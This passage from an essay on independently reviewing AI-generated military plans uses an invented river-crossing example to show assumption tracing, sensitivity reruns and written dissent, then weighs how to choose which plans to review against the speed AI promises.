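Reviewers also need to be independent of the people who own, sell and use the system. The office that runs an AI programme wants people to adopt it, the vendor wants the contract renewed, and the planners want their plan approved. All three can help the reviewers understand the tool, but none should choose which plans the reviewers examine, prepare their data or edit their findings. The British directive recommends an independent ethics assurance mechanism for large or ethically risky AI projects, and that mechanism could include these reviews. But somebody who checks a project's ethics may not be able to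 question a scheme of manoeuvre. A review office would still need rights like those on Israel's list, especially the right to choose its own subjects.

The office will have influence only if the commander must reply to its objections in writing before approving the plan. Gerber finds a precedent in the 2015 revision of the American rules for intelligence analysts, which requires them to record why they set credible alternatives aside. The reply could be one sentence accepting the objection, ordering a check, or explaining the decision to proceed. The reviewers should have a deadline, after which the commander may approve the plan without them, so that the office cannot block a plan by working slowly.

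### A plan to cross a river

An invented plan shows how a review might work. A division orders one of its brigades to hold a road junction on the far side of a river by 06:00 on Thursday. The brigade has 480 vehicles and 100 metres of floating bridge. On Tuesday its AI tool offers three options: cross at a northern site, cross at a southern site, or pretend to cross in the south and then cross in the north. The staff prefers the northern site. The bridge would open at midnight, 80 vehicles would cross every hour, and the last would be over at exactly 06:00.

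Before reading the AI's options, one of two reviewers drafts an alternative from the division's order, the map and the raw reports. An hour later the reviewer has a rough plan in which infantry cross by boat after dark and take the junction, and the vehicles follow when the bridge is ready. This plan may be worse than the AI's, since infantry without vehicles could be in serious trouble if enemy tanks arrived, but it gives the office a comparison that did not come from the same tool. The reviewer has to write it first because reading the AI's options could lead them to anchor on those options, as the team in the US Army War College's wargame did.

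**List the assumptions and trace them.** Meanwhile the second reviewer goes through the AI-written plan, lists what has to be true for it to work and looks for the source of each claim:

| Assumption | Source | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge can carry the heaviest vehicle | Manufacturer's load table | Supported |
| The river is 90 metres wide | Engineers' survey from August | Caveated |
| 80 vehicles can cross every hour | Training records, all from daytime | Caveated |
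| The enemy has one company on the far bank | Intelligence summary that says "at least one company" | Caveated |
| The bridging unit arrives by 22:00 | None; the model assumed a typical road speed | Unsupported |

The office can trace some of these problems through the records. The model's draft said "at least one company", but a planner cut "at least" to fit the sentence on a slide. It is now November, after a week of rain, and according to a report in the brigade's own files, the river has risen by a metre and a half. The list of sources retrieved shows that the tool never opened that report. If the water is now more than 100 metres across, the bridge won't reach the other side.

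The plan also has no slack. If only 60 vehicles an hour can cross in the dark, the last one will arrive at 08:00. A reviewer can work this out in a minute without a model.

The review office could look for what the options share. All three use the floating bridge, rely on the August survey and try to get every vehicle across before dawn. The boat plan makes this obvious. The division asked the brigade to hold a junction by 06:00, which doesn't require all 480 vehicles to be across by then.

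The prompts show that the planner limited all three options to bridging the river. The planner had first asked how to take the junction, and one of the tool's five answers was to send infantry by boat. The planner rejected that answer and asked for "three ways to bridge the river". A reviewer who saw only the three finished options would have blamed the AI for the narrow range, but a better model would not have prevented it.

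The second reviewer then reruns the tool, changing one input at a time. In one version the river is 120 metres wide, in another the bridging unit is two hours late, in a third the enemy has three companies, and a fourth uses the planner's original question. Models can answer the same question differently each time, so the reviewer runs each version five times and does the same with the original for comparison.

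Suppose the tool abandons the bridge every time the river is 120 metres wide, but recommends the northern site however many companies the enemy has. The first result confirms that the choice to use the bridge depends on the width. The second could mean that the northern site is the best choice against any likely enemy, or that the tool is failing to account for the enemy's strength, and somebody who understands river crossings has to decide which. Running the tool again can show what its recommendation depends on, but the office needs another source for the river's actual width.

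The office records its dissent in a one-page note. The reviewers write that the river is probably more than 100 metres wide at the northern site, and that the plan fails if it is. An engineer patrol could measure the width that night, and they recommend that the staff prepare the boats as a backup until it reports. They also state that they believe the objection about the river but included the boat plan only to test the other options, so the commander knows which part is authentic dissent.

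The commander orders the patrol and replies in writing that the boats will be ready by Wednesday noon. The staff attaches the note and the reply to the plan, and the office enters its claim in a dated register. If the river turns out to be 95 metres wide, anyone who checks the register will see that the reviewers were wrong.

### Four plans out of twenty

If the river-crossing review takes four hours of work, two reviewers could finish it in about two hours. Sketching the alternative and tracing the sources would take an hour each, and listing the assumptions, comparing the options, rerunning the tool and writing the note would take half an hour each. This estimate is optimistic for a whole brigade's plan, so it is a lower limit.

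Two reviewers who each work eight hours a day can review four plans between them. If the headquarters produces 20 plans a day, the other 16 go unreviewed. Reviewing all 20 would take ten people, more than 4 per cent of the 235 red team positions that Oren found in the entire US Army. If AI doubles the number of plans to 40, the two reviewers will cover a tenth of them.

The review office should concentrate on a plan's assumptions, since the planners' own validators can check the lines. Lawrence quotes an Army official named Creed on the use of language models by the service's doctrine writers: "Humans will review every line". That is a good rule for a manual, but even at two minutes a page, 20 plans of 50 pages each would take 33 hours to read, and reading every line would not reveal a report that the model never opened.

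The office therefore needs a rule for choosing among plans. Suppose that 4 of the day's 20 plans have high stakes, and that a serious mistake in one of them would do 10 units of damage, while a mistake in an ordinary plan would do 1 unit. Suppose also that 4 of the 20 are unlike anything the staff or the tool has handled before. These novel plans each have a 40 per cent chance of containing a serious mistake, compared with 15 per cent for the rest, but they are no more likely than the others to have high stakes. On average, 4 plans a day would contain a serious mistake, and these mistakes would do 11.2 units of damage in total if nobody caught them.

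| How the office picks four plans | Flawed plans among them, on average | Damage at risk in them, on average |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| The most novel | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| The highest stakes | 0.8 | 8.0 |

With these numbers, stakes are a better guide than novelty for choosing which plans to review, because they cover the most damage. Choosing by novelty would still find the most mistakes, and stakes would not be the better guide if a mistake in an important plan did only twice as much damage as one elsewhere. Lieutenant General Wilson's 1975 conditions for appointing a devil's advocate at the CIA were also mainly about stakes. The British directive singles out novel and contentious uses of AI as well as uses that involve physical force, so it covers both novelty and stakes.

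Both rules depend on somebody's judgment, which planners can influence. A staff that wants to avoid a review can describe its plan as routine. The British directive rates the ethical risk of an AI system after accounting for safeguards. A review office should not rank plans this way, because the river crossing might look fairly safe on the assumption that the bridge would reach, and reviewers need to question that assumption.

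Random selection is harder to avoid, and only a random sample can show how often unreviewed plans are wrong. The office could choose three plans by stakes and draw the fourth at random from the rest. Somebody outside the planning staff should make the draw. In the example, this method covers 6.3 units of damage instead of 8.0, but after 30 days the office has a random sample of 30 plans. If 6 of them contain serious mistakes, the true rate among the plans it did not choose by stakes is probably between about 8 and 39 per cent. This range is wide, but it would show a commander who had thought the rate was 1 per cent that it is probably much higher.

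The office can also check assumptions that several plans share. If 12 of the 20 plans use the August survey, one measurement of the river tests that assumption in all 12. Plans are more likely to share assumptions when every team asks the same AI model to search the same files. One mistake can then spread quickly through the headquarters, but a small office can also correct many plans at once. Reviewers could decide where to look by keeping a running list of the sources that plans cite most often.

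### Does review waste the time that AI saves?

Armed forces are buying these tools largely for speed, because even a carefully reviewed plan is useless if the enemy acts first. The Pentagon (Department of War, 2026) lists AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" among its seven priority projects. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that a Navy strategy adopts the department's view that moving too slowly is riskier than using imperfectly aligned AI, which does not always do what its users intend.

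The river example suggests that the delay from a review is often modest. US Army headquarters try to use only a third of the available time, leaving the rest to subordinate units. With 72 hours until the crossing, the brigade staff has 24. If AI cuts the staff's work from 24 hours to 18, a two-hour review still leaves four of the six hours saved. Much of the review can also happen while the staff is drafting, because the reviewer who builds the alternative does not need to see the plan.

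The review might even save time. Suppose a unit loses a day when it discovers at the riverbank that its bridge is too short. Two-hour reviews would save as much time as they take if they prevented one such failure in every 12 plans. If a fifth of plans are seriously flawed, as in the example, and each flaw would cause a day's delay, reviewers would have to catch and correct a little over 40 per cent of the flaws. That is possible, but no trial has measured it. Gerber argues similarly, without numbers, that it is better to discover a mistake in the briefing room than on the battlefield.

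AI can also make a challenge easier to accept. Gerber's planners at Central Command did not want to complicate an already complex plan, and rewriting an order by hand takes a tired staff many hours. If an AI tool can rewrite the order as quickly as the 101st Airborne's tool drafted its orders, the staff has one less reason to defend a bad assumption. Denzel argues that faster drafting should lead commanders to slow down, because it shows them where they need to exercise judgment.

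The objection about speed is right for decisions that take minutes. A crew choosing weapons for targets in a simulated air battle can't wait two hours for a second opinion, and a review office that insisted on one would soon lose its access. Built-in limits make more sense for these decisions. The office can still examine the tool beforehand and a random sample of its recommendations afterwards, and send written objections to whoever decides whether crews should keep using it.
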